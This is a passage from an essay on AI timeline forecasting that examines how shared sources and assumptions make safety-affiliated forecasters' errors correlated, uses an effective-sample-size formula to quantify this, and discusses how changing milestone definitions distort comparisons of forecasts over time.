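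Safety-affiliated forecasters read each other's work closely, so ten of them changing their forecasts is much weaker evidence than ten independent changes would be. The clearest case is the METR report on Anthropic, which was the biggest single influence on the November update by Lifland and colleagues. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" from the same report towards earlier automation of AI research, and a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress then speeds up until it reaches superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues had already used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their methods. Cotra, who works at METR, and Tadepalli both wrote explainers that used the Anthropic polls to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI.

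If METR made a mistake, all these forecasts contain it, and the same is true of any mistaken assumption they share. Tadepalli argues that the safety community generally treats the step from automated AI research to expert performance in every field as just another milestone of AI research. If forecasters all make that assumption, checking each other's calculations won't test it.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

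$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Take the 59 people who answered the survey at the existential security summit. With a correlation of 0.2 they would be worth about five independent forecasters, and with 0.5 about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The surveyed researchers are not exempt, since wording and publicity affect them all. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 people who gave HLMI dates in 2023 would be worth about ten.

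The surveyed researchers' errors are probably less correlated than the safety analysts' errors, because most of the researchers don't study one another's forecasts. But their lack of interest in forecasting also makes their individual answers poor. The safety analysts have thought much harder about timelines, but they have done most of that thinking together.

People can use the same model and still reach different forecasts. Kokotajlo has recalled going through Cotra's 2020 spreadsheet, changing the inputs that seemed wrong, and getting a median of around 2030, twenty years before hers. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose the date first and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuition still played a central part. On either account, the spreadsheet was not independent support for both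 dates, and choosing between them required evidence about the disputed inputs.

### Milestones that changed along the way

Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in definitions and assumptions rather than beliefs. Cotra's later use of a lower threshold for TAI exaggerates how far her forecast moved. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began assuming that nobody would deliberately slow development, which would also bring its dates forward without any new evidence about AI. The surveyed researchers' forecasts are easier to compare over time in this respect, because AI Impacts used the same definition of HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

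Kokotajlo's record, by contrast, may understate how far his forecast moved. Mowshowitz distinguishes several meanings of "timeline", including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. If Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would come before AGI, his AGI date in November 2020 was later than 2030, and his move to 2027 was larger than three years.

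Cotra's probabilities for 2036 would have made an almost ideal record if the definition had stayed fixed, because readers could have seen whether the probability of one event by one deadline rose or fell. If a forecaster published twenty or thirty forecasts of this kind, with deadlines a year or two apart and milestones ranging from coding to wiring a house, critics would have something to test before AGI arrives.
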